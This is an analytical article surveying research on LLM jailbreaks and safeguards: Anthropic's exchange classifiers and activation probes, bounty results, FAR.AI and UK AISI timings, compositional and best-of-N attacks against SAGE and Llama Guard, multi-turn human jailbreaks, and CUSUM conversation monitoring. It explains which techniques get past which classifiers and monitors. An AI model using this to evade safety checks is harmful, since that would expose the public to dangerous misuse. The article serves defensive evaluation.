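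### Reading the question and answer together

Anthropic's fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It first checks the prompt alone, as the input classifier did, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, using the whole conversation as context. For example, a paragraph about clouds and snow looks suspicious beside an instruction to use those words for lemons and sugar. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to catch once the model starts to answer, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data.

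Cunningham and colleagues found that the exchange classifier needed no special training, because their ordinary input classifier worked when they also gave it the answer. The weakness therefore came largely from what text each classifier received, and more training on metaphors would have helped the old output classifier only to a limited extent. But the new design used about 50% more computing power than the old pair, because a larger model now processed every answer.

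To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a two-stage system, or cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a large one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, since each one only triggers a second check. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cost 28% as much to run as the original pair of classifiers.

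The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

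The training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word cannot trigger a flag. It also gives the most weight to the passages the probe rates most likely to be harmful. Otherwise, a conversation that turned harmful near the end would train the probe to score its harmless beginning as harmful. In use, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their raw scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

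A probe may also help with ciphers that a small external classifier cannot read, because it uses the main model's own processing. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the mistakes of the probe and the external classifier were less similar than those of two external classifiers, and together the probe and classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues did not break these results down by attack family, so the probe's advantage on ciphers is a guess.

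The final version refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which had a published refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first-generation system, which refused 0.073% in the 2026 tests. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly fewer requests than the final version.

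### Twenty-one serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems by how often paid participants found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, which assume that each query had the same small chance of success.

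| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 | 28% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the old pair, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. For the cascade, the same calculation gives about 11%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the old pair, a gap at least this large in their favor would occur about 4% of the time. The newer designs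 are probably better than the old pair, but the counts are too small to rank the newer designs against one another.

Queries are also a poor measure of effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and sent 198,000 queries, or almost two a minute, so many must have been small variations or automated. To leave out people who were not red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their messages refused by the classifier. A more permissive classifier would exclude more users, which would affect the rate regardless of how good the attacks were.

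Other conditions changed between tests. The old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered only some questions. The sample questions should have made success easier, while the new rewards may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

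The discovery times come from even fewer cases. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions against the old pair, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. One did so against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours. If discovery times are exponentially distributed, as random waiting times often are, a single case would exceed the average of four others by this factor about 7% of the time with no difference between the systems. The hours are also self-reported, and the average leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

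The single vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery against every other system took less time. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, so this comparison favors the system with the fewest discoveries.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade. If the cascade were as vulnerable as the old pair, there would be about a 9% chance that all four known universal jailbreaks would be against the old pair, so the absence looks like moderately good evidence of improvement against attackers like the bounty's participants. Experts outside the program were better equipped, and a footnote in the paper discloses that they did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final version, a run without universal jailbreaks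 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards for several companies before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more detail on the rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours that Davies had described. These are the times one expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The expert used an already public attack on the earlier system but had to develop a new one for the later system.

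That contrast is an instance of displacement, because a skilled attacker gave up a known method that no longer worked and invented another. The institute did not say whether either method relied on disguise or meaning. It also reported on two systems, not a trend, and both were broken. Its testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined.

Jailbreaking takes extra effort only on the subjects a company has chosen to defend. Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to ask about fraud instead, but can easily try another company's chatbot rather than change technique. Tests of a single system cannot detect this form of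 displacement.

OpenAI's models have also become harder to break, but they can still be broken. In April 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, its safeguards include a fast first check followed by a slower one, and classifiers that monitor internal activations, much like Anthropic's final design.

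### The same attacks on four companies' models

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared leading models under the same conditions in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 techniques, many from public sources. The techniques included personas, false authority, unfinished documents and encodings. A program generated 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500. The team counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

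| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

When an expert chose the combinations, rather than chance, the share of attacks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, the two weaker models. But across the ten pairings of these models with the five areas, the expert's attacks did best where the random ones did best, so expertise did not reveal new kinds of weakness.

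FAR.AI also estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search found none for the other two models, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for them. An attacker who learned from each failure might spend far less, because the test used only fixed prompts, not methods that adjust to the target's answers.

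FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK institute had broken its safeguards in six hours a few months earlier. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the weakness since then, or the institute's experts may have used an attack outside FAR.AI's collection. GPT-5.5 also lacked the activation classifiers introduced in GPT-5.6, so it is hard to credit them for GPT-5.6's success.

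The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas were similar or higher. The same 67 techniques were available against both versions. A count of successes on Grok would therefore make attacks appear to move away from biology, although the attackers had changed nothing and the probable cause was uneven protection.

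*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many known jailbreaks still worked on three Claude models in tests by 0DIN, a bug-bounty program for AI models. The number fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN finished testing.

Anthropic did so in June 2026 after a directive from the US government, which was responding to a jailbreak. Willison (2026) reports that the company described the jailbreak as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Counts of universal jailbreaks exclude such cases by design, but a narrow jailbreak may matter a great deal if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published when it restored access to Fable 5, therefore treats breadth as one of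 four factors, along with how much an attacker gains, how easily the attacker can use the result, and how easily others could find the technique.

Cybersecurity is also harder to cover with a list of forbidden subjects. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same program, as with the nurse and the impostor. Fable 5's classifiers therefore block most such requests, whoever is asking, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Anthropic also set a wider "safety margin" than on earlier models, so the classifiers block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Attackers then gain little by falsely claiming to be security testers, but real testers also lose the help.

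## Whether stacking techniques beats using them alone

Layered safeguards such as Anthropic's give attackers a reason to combine techniques, but a successful combination is weak evidence that combining helped. One of the techniques might have worked as well alone, as gradual escalation did in the Sapienza challenge. To find out, researchers have to test each technique alone as well as the combination.

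### Searching for chains that work

In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) treated a jailbreak as a chain of text transformations. Each transformation takes a text and returns a changed one, for instance by translating it, writing it in Base64 or adding a persona in front. The output of one becomes the input of the next:

final prompt = Tₙ( … T₂( T₁(request) ) … )

In the bakery example, the apprentice's story in Morse code is a chain of two steps.

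A language model then searched for good chains. In each round, it received 15 chains from a pool and proposed 20 new ones. A program tested each new chain on five harmful requests and added it to the pool if it beat the pool's average. The targets were six models from before 2025: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3.

The search produced 10,460 chains. Chains with more steps generally had a higher average attack success rate (ASR), here the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Doumbouya and colleagues took this as support for a 2023 suggestion by Wei and colleagues that combined attacks succeed more often than their parts. In a retest on 50 requests, the best chain for each model beat the best of 22 earlier attacks by 10 to 50 percentage points. On GPT-4o, the best chain succeeded for 94% of requests.

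The most successful chains mostly recombined human-designed transformations. The search also produced Morse code, Pig Latin and ROT13, probably because the starting pool contained a Base64 attack. The common steps in the best chains varied by target model, and many chains worked poorly on other models. One chain from the search against Llama 3 70B succeeded for 90% of requests on that model and 82% on GPT-4o, but for only 2% on the smaller Llama 3 8B.

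The rise with chain length is weaker evidence for stacking than it looks, because the search did not choose the number of steps at random. It kept successful chains and built new ones from them, so a long chain often had successful ancestors. A chain of five steps may succeed because of two of them, while the other three do nothing. Five requests are also very few for scoring a chain. A chain that works half the time will get five out of five about 3% of the time, so among thousands of chains some high scores are luck. Luck has less effect on the retest, which used 50 requests.

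Anthropic noticed the stream of harmful requests and put extra filters on the researchers' account, so the retest measured Claude with more protection than an ordinary user would have had. The best chains still succeeded for 82% of requests on Claude 3 Haiku and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Every pair of twelve transformations

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by testing every pair of 12 simple transformations in both orders, for 132 combinations. They ran each combination on 520 harmful requests and three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model, without any added defenses. A language model carried out each rewrite, and the process did not adapt to the target's answers.

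A pair had to pass two tests. Completeness requires that both transformations still be recognizable in the final prompt. If the second rewrite wipes out the first, the result is really a single technique. Validity requires that the pair work better than each part alone:

ASR(A, then B) > max( ASR(A), ASR(B) )

The ASR here is the share of requests that got an answer both unsafe and in line with the original aim. For each pair, Bugnot and colleagues calculated it only from prompts in which both transformations survived. They also excluded pairs with fewer such prompts than the median, which was 134 of 520 on DeepSeek.

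Most of the transformations did little by themselves. The table gives the ASR for eight of the twelve.

| Transformation used alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False claims about what is acceptable | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Faulty moral argument | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
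| Cipher | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stray symbols and misspellings | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Without fiction, the mean of the other eleven falls to 7.3% on DeepSeek, 9.8% on GPT-3.5 and 3.4% on GPT-4.

Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. The rest lost one of their parts, survived too rarely to count, or did no better than the stronger part alone.

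Garbling the text as the first step was especially likely to fail the completeness test, probably because the model doing the next rewrite tidies the text. If the bakery customer misspells the question and then has someone turn it into a story, the story will most likely be spelled correctly. False claims about what is acceptable survived much better, in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

A pair of techniques can fail even when both transformations survive in the prompt. Bugnot and colleagues paired an instruction to ignore earlier rules with garbling, translation, ciphers or paraphrase. On average, both transformations survived in 338 of the 520 prompts, but these pairs got a harmful answer only 0.76% of the time.

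Many apparent gains from stacking came from fiction. Adding a fictional scenario after a weak transformation raised the success rate sharply compared with the weak transformation alone, but the rate was usually still lower than for fiction alone. For example, on GPT-4, a false claim of special access succeeded 2.8% of the time and a fictional scenario succeeded 46.6% of the time. If combining them succeeded 40% of the time, that would be about fourteen times the rate for the false claim, but still lower than the rate for fiction alone.

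The gains also transferred poorly between models. Adding sample exchanges after a translation, a faulty moral argument or a false claim about what is acceptable helped on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair improved on all three models. This seems to conflict with one of their tables, which marks false claims followed by fiction as a gain on every model. The marked gains may be over only one of the two techniques in a pair.

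The figure of 5% to 14% is rough for other reasons too. A pair counts as valid if it beats its stronger part by any margin, so a pair exactly as good as that part could pass almost half the time by chance. But the researchers had already set aside about half the pairs, so the share that passed is about twice as high among the pairs they tested for validity. A pair's success rate also comes from a subset of the requests, while its parts' rates come from all 520. If both transformations tend to survive in requests that models refuse less often, a pair will look better than it is.

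An attacker may also be free to send the techniques in separate messages. If two techniques succeed with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If fiction and a faulty moral argument succeeded independently of each other on GPT-4, at least one would work for 54% of requests when each was tried separately. For someone who can try twice, a stack of the two would have to beat that 54% to be worth using, not just the 46.6% that the better technique achieves alone. The true figure for separate attempts is probably lower than 54%, because some requests are hard for both techniques.

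The pair study and *h4rm3l* can be reconciled, because stacking can help an attacker who can make many attempts even if most combinations don't beat their parts. Suppose only one new combination in ten does. A combination picked at random will usually be no improvement, but a round of 20 proposals has an 88% chance of containing at least one improvement, which a search can keep while discarding the others.

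### What a hundred tries can do

Repetition can itself be one of the stacked techniques. In an attack called best-of-N, a program sends up to N randomly altered versions of a request until one works. The original method scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, combined this repetition with an encoding that presents the request as a computer program for the model to complete.

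This encoding is a surface obfuscation because the request keeps its meaning, although it also makes the request look like a programming task. The encoded prompt was the same on every try, but the answers differed because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random.

Zhang and colleagues attacked four open-weight models from 2024 with 100 harmful requests, making 100 tries per request, and used GPT-5 mini as the judge. In the main experiment, the models used SAGE, a published self-check defense that instructs the model to assess a request and then answer it in the same response.

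The table gives the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded. For a single try, it gives the average success rate over all tries.

| Attack on a model protected by SAGE | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise, 100 tries | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Code encoding, 1 try | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Code encoding, 100 tries | 67% | 22% | 15% |
| Code encoding, 100 tries, operationally useful answers only | 24% | 8% | 1% |

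For the last row, the judge graded each successful answer again and counted it as useful only if it had specifics such as quantities or an ordered procedure. On Llama 3.1 8B, 53% of the successful answers had no such specifics, for instance because the model had filled in the program with placeholders or restated the task. Gemma gave only one useful answer, which is too few to distinguish from zero. Its count of all successes was also unstable, falling from 15 to 8 when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave harmful answers to 22 requests, and 6 of those answers were useful.

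The success rate for fewer than 100 tries follows from the stored results. If *k* of the *M* stored tries for a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N tries includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N tries out of M. The fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. Averaging the result over all requests gives the ASR for N tries. For example, if 5 of 100 stored tries succeeded, an attacker has a 5% chance with one try, about a 42% chance within 10, and certain success with all 100.

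The formula assumes that the tries differ from one another, but in Zhang and colleagues' early runs they did not. They had switched off the randomness in the target model, so a hundred tries with the unchanging code prompt were nearly identical. Each answer looked normal, and they noticed the problem only when they counted how many different prompts they had sent. They then turned the randomness on and reran the whole experiment.

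Zhang and colleagues call their combination superadditive because 67% is about nine times the sum of 4.7% and 3%. This comparison exaggerates the synergy, because the 4.7% is for one encoded try, while the 3% is for a hundred noisy tries and the 67% is for a hundred encoded ones. If the encoding had a 4.7% chance on every try for every request, 100 tries would succeed for 99% of requests. The actual 67% is lower because the successes were concentrated in some of the requests. Most of the gain therefore comes from repeated tries, which would help any attack that sometimes works. Comparing single tries is more informative, and on those the encoding got past SAGE 4.7% of the time and character noise only 0.03% of the time.

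Repeated tries also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one success after 100 failed tries. The judge does not seem to make this mistake with plain refusals, since it found no successes among 20,000 answers from Qwen and Gemma to noisy requests. Half-finished programs are harder to grade, which is another reason to give more weight to the count of useful answers.

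A defense can also look much stronger when each request is tried only once than it is against an attacker who keeps trying. In a later run on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries with the code encoding, while the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries per request, the attack had succeeded on 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under Llama Guard. SAGE's rare failures were spread over many requests, while most of Llama Guard's were on the same few.

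Semantic smoothing, which paraphrases a prompt several times and takes a vote, shows an even larger gap on Llama 3.1 8B. It cut the success rate of a single encoded try from 50% to 33%, but after 100 tries the attack still succeeded for 93 requests, compared with 95 without the defense. The defense helped this little even though its internal judge had access to the unencoded request, which a real defender would not have. It worked better on Gemma, where it reduced the number of requests for which the attack succeeded from 97 to 54.

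### Encoding beats one defense, rewording the other

The code prompt uses an encoding, while the noisy prompts change from try to try. To separate these two factors, Zhang and colleagues ran further combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 tries for each of the 100 requests. They tested SAGE and, separately, Llama Guard 3, which screened the input. The table shows how many requests had at least one successful try.

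| Prompt | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, always the same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character noise, new each time | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Fluent rewording, new each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code encoding, always the same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code encoding of a rewording, new each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE failed because of the encoding. Repeating each plain request 100 times succeeded for 7 requests, while doing the same with the encoded versions succeeded for 67. Also varying the wording of the encoded requests added 7 more (95% interval −2 to 16), so it may not have helped.

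Llama Guard failed because of the rewording. The fixed code prompt succeeded for 13 requests, and varying its wording raised this to 57. The same rewordings without the code succeeded for 52, so encoding them as code added only 5 (95% interval −8 to 17).

A guard classifier normally gives the same text the same verdict, so there is usually no point in sending it again. When the wording of the code prompt stayed the same, Llama Guard blocked all 100 copies for 86 of the requests and passed all 100 for 10. But each new wording gives the attacker another chance to find a version that the classifier misjudges.

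SAGE behaves differently because the model that answers the request also judges it, and both steps involve chance. Repeating an identical prompt can therefore produce a different verdict. To test this, Zhang and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, to zero. The code encoding then succeeded for 16 requests under SAGE instead of 59. Without a defense, the number fell only from 96 to 83. (The 59 is lower than the earlier 67 because they had corrected a mistake in the encoding.) Under SAGE, the number also fell from 17 to 1 on Qwen and from 12 to 0 on Gemma.

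Zhang and colleagues recommend running the safety check as a separate, deterministic step. Their results support this only in part. With SelfDefend, a published defense that uses a separate model to check the request, the code encoding still succeeded for about 20 requests on each target. That is far better than SAGE's 59 on Llama 3.1 8B, but slightly worse than its 17 on Qwen and clearly worse than its 12 on Gemma. So a separate check mainly makes protection more even across models. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests such a check would refuse.

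SAGE's effectiveness depends heavily on whether a model acts on its own assessment. Qwen and Gemma openly refused about 97% of the encoded requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 33%, and often wrote the assessment without acting on it. Requiring a clear verdict at the end of the assessment made SAGE weaker on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted it would help. On Qwen, the number of requests for which the attack succeeded rose from 22 to 86.

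Guard classifiers also differ from one another. For the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, Zhang and colleagues measured separately how often prompts passed the classifier and how often the model then complied. In the WildGuard tests, a program first removed unusual capitals and spacing from each prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 requests had at least one version pass the classifier, followed by how many then received a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B.

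| Prompt | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard with text cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise, new each time | 53 passed, 16 succeeded | 93 passed, 78 succeeded |
| Fluent rewording, new each time | 86 passed, 52 succeeded | 67 passed, 26 succeeded |
| Code encoding, always the same | 14 passed, 13 succeeded | 60 passed, 58 succeeded |

With Llama Guard in place, fluent rewording succeeded for three times as many requests as noise did, but with WildGuard it succeeded for only a third as many. The text cleaning did not help much against noise because it didn't unscramble the letters, and all 100 versions of each request were still different afterward. If a company replaced one of these classifiers with the other, the successful attacks would shift between garbled and fluent text even if attackers kept sending the same prompts.

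The code encoding rarely got past Llama Guard, but when it did, the model nearly always complied. Noisy prompts got past Llama Guard on more requests, but the model then often refused them. Testing Llama Guard alone would therefore make the noise look like the greater threat, although the two attacks succeeded a similar number of times, 16 and 13.

### When a combination adds something

This experiment tested only one combination of two prompt techniques, a prompt that encoded a new rewording of the request on each try. It succeeded for more requests than either technique alone in every comparison Zhang and colleagues could make, so it would pass Bugnot and colleagues' validity test against Llama Guard. But it never beat the better technique by more than 7 requests in 100, and its gains against the two defenses could be due to chance. Against a single defense, nearly all its success came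 from whichever technique that defense handled badly.

The combination has a clearer advantage for an attacker who does not know which defense is in place. If SAGE and Llama Guard are equally likely, the unchanging code prompt succeeds for an average of 40 requests in 100, because it does well against SAGE and badly against Llama Guard. The code prompt with varied wording averages about 65. An adaptive attacker who can find out which defense is running has less need to stack techniques.

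Stacking should help most against layered defenses like Anthropic's, where each part of the attack can deal with a different layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that defenders combine a guard classifier with a self-check like SAGE, since the classifier blocks most of the unchanging code prompts that get past SAGE, and SAGE stops nearly all the noisy prompts that get past the classifier. They did not test the pair against encoded rewordings, which did well against each defense separately. Such an attack would have to get past both defenses on the same try, so it could succeed much less often than against either one.

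Combined techniques must also not undo each other, and the model must still be able to understand the result. Misspelling a request doesn't help if a later rewrite corrects the spelling, and each extra layer of code or cipher is another thing the model can misread. This limits what an attacker can achieve by adding steps, and it may be one reason the best chains in *h4rm3l* differed so much from model to model.

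These experiments make it risky to count compositional attacks as a separate family. Many of the successful prompts in the pair study combined fiction with another technique, although fiction alone usually worked better. Attackers may add the extra techniques out of habit, in which case a growing share of combined prompts among the successes would be weak evidence that combining helps. Researchers can check whether it does by removing one technique at a time and rerunning the attack.

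Zhang and colleagues combined an encoding with repetition to attack SAGE, but the encoding was the part that mattered. Repeating the plain request achieved almost nothing, and varying the wording made no clear difference. The defense failed because the model handled a harmful request differently when it arrived as code. A survey that classified the attack as compositional because of the repetition might therefore mistake the result for evidence that attackers have moved beyond disguised text. Fluent rewording without the code might also have worked, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it against SAGE.

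## Harmful requests spread over a conversation

An attacker can also spread a compositional attack over several messages, like the bakery customer who spreads questions about the lemon cake over three days. A filter that checks each message separately detects only three ordinary questions about cake. The attacker can also learn from each answer before sending the next message, which isn't possible when the whole request is in one prompt.

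An attacker can also escalate gradually. The customer might start with small talk about baking, get the chatbot to describe the cake, and ask for slightly more each time until it recites the recipe. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defense for conversations, describes this as partial compliance that gradually accumulates. The most effective persuasion technique in the Wharton experiment was a two-message version of this, in which the first message asks for something easier. Escalation usually ends with an answer that is harmful by itself, so an output classifier can catch it without seeing the earlier messages. When an attacker splits a request, each answer may be harmless, and only the full set reveals the secret.

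### People against four hardened models

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, against people who could hold a whole conversation with them. Two of the defenses, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content, so it may break off or write gibberish. LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

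Li and colleagues used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They ran six automated attacks, including optimized suffixes and PAIR, all of which had to succeed with a single prompt. They also gave the requests to experienced red-teamers, who worked in an ordinary chat window for up to 30 minutes per request. If an attempt succeeded only partly or a reviewer rejected it, another person started from scratch. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

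| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% |
| At least one of the automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| People in conversation | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |

The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, which may have used different settings. DERTA had already failed against the automated attacks, so conversations added relatively little. The RR and LAT models, however, looked far safer in the automated tests than they were against human attackers. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the model.

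The human and automated attacks differed in both the attacker and the number of messages. People could also vary how randomly the model answered, and up to three of them worked on each request, while the automated attacks ran at their default settings. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. Their employer, Scale AI, sells red-teaming, so it has an interest in showing that automated tests are not enough. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to confirm every success, human or automated, so the grading did not favor people.

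Li and colleagues did not limit the number of messages, and 91.6% of the successful attacks by people took more than one. This shows how skilled people prefer to work, but not that a single message would have failed. People succeeded on 685 of the 960 combinations of model and request (71%), and did so with a single message on roughly 6%. If the researchers had allowed only one message, the success rate could have been almost anywhere between 6% and 71%. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to test both people and programs with one message and with many.

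Some later studies examine parts of these attacks separately. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) removes an attacker's earlier messages and keeps the later ones unchanged, to measure how much of the conversation history the attack needs. *MT-JailBench* (2026) breaks conversation attacks into standard components so that researchers can change one at a time.

The 2024 results also don't show that hardening made people use more messages, because the red-teamers did not attack an unhardened Llama 3 for comparison. But in an optional survey by Li and colleagues, some red-teamers described changing tactics because of a defense. One had often broken CYGNET with a game of opposites, but found LAT almost immune to it and had to take a different approach. Others found that fiction, normally one of their most reliable techniques, did little against RR, so they gave dangerous things new names.

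RR was triggered by certain words in the model's own answers, so people found ways to keep those words out. Participants in Anthropic's later bounty programs did much the same when they faced an output classifier. RR also disrupted harmless conversations. One red-teamer reported that the answer to a question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease.

### Adding up evidence over several messages

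A monitor can combine weak signs of harm from several messages instead of judging each message separately. One way to do this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a rule that statisticians developed to detect a change in a stream of measurements. Suppose a classifier gives message *i* a harmfulness score *sᵢ*. The evidence from that message is

ℓᵢ = log( P(sᵢ | attack) ÷ P(sᵢ | ordinary conversation) )

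This is positive if the score is more common in attacks, negative if it is more common in ordinary conversations, and zero if it is equally common in both. The monitor keeps a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0

and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Because the total cannot fall below zero, an attacker can't build up credit with a long, friendly opening.

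The table shows two invented conversations with a threshold of 3.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, increasingly suspicious messages | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Evidence, harmless-looking messages | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

No single message in the suspicious conversation comes close to the threshold of 3, but the first four together set off the alarm. The harmless-looking conversation never comes near the threshold, even if its aim is just as harmful.

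For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting an attack is close to the shortest possible. This guarantee holds only if the evidence is, on average, negative in ordinary conversations and positive once an attack begins. Pratap and colleagues tested that condition in their 2026 audit, using four-message attacks on the same six open-weight models they had tested with single prompts. They ran 1,000 conversations per model.

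| Model | Successful attacks | Conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Four of these models, including DeepSeek-R1, had refused every single-message prompt. Those prompts were fixed texts, so the number of messages may not be the only reason for the difference. Of the 2,526 successful conversation attacks, 2,220 (87.9%) set off no alarm.

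The monitor also raised an alarm in 523 of the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms and call the conversations "clean". But they describe the whole test as consisting of attacks, so many of the 523 alarms may have correctly flagged attacks that failed. If an alarm ended the conversation, some may even have prevented a jailbreak. Even if every alarm was correct, the monitor flagged only 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 13.8%.

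CUSUM cannot detect an attack whose messages each look ordinary. A message that is equally common in attacks and ordinary conversations adds nothing to the running total of evidence. Slightly suspicious messages do add to it, but may not reach the threshold in time. At an average of 0.1 per message, the total takes about 30 messages to reach a threshold of 3, and the attacks in the audit lasted four messages.

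The information is in how the messages fit together. The evidence from a whole conversation of messages x₁, …, xₙ is

Σᵢ log( P(xᵢ | earlier messages, attack) ÷ P(xᵢ | earlier messages, ordinary conversation) )

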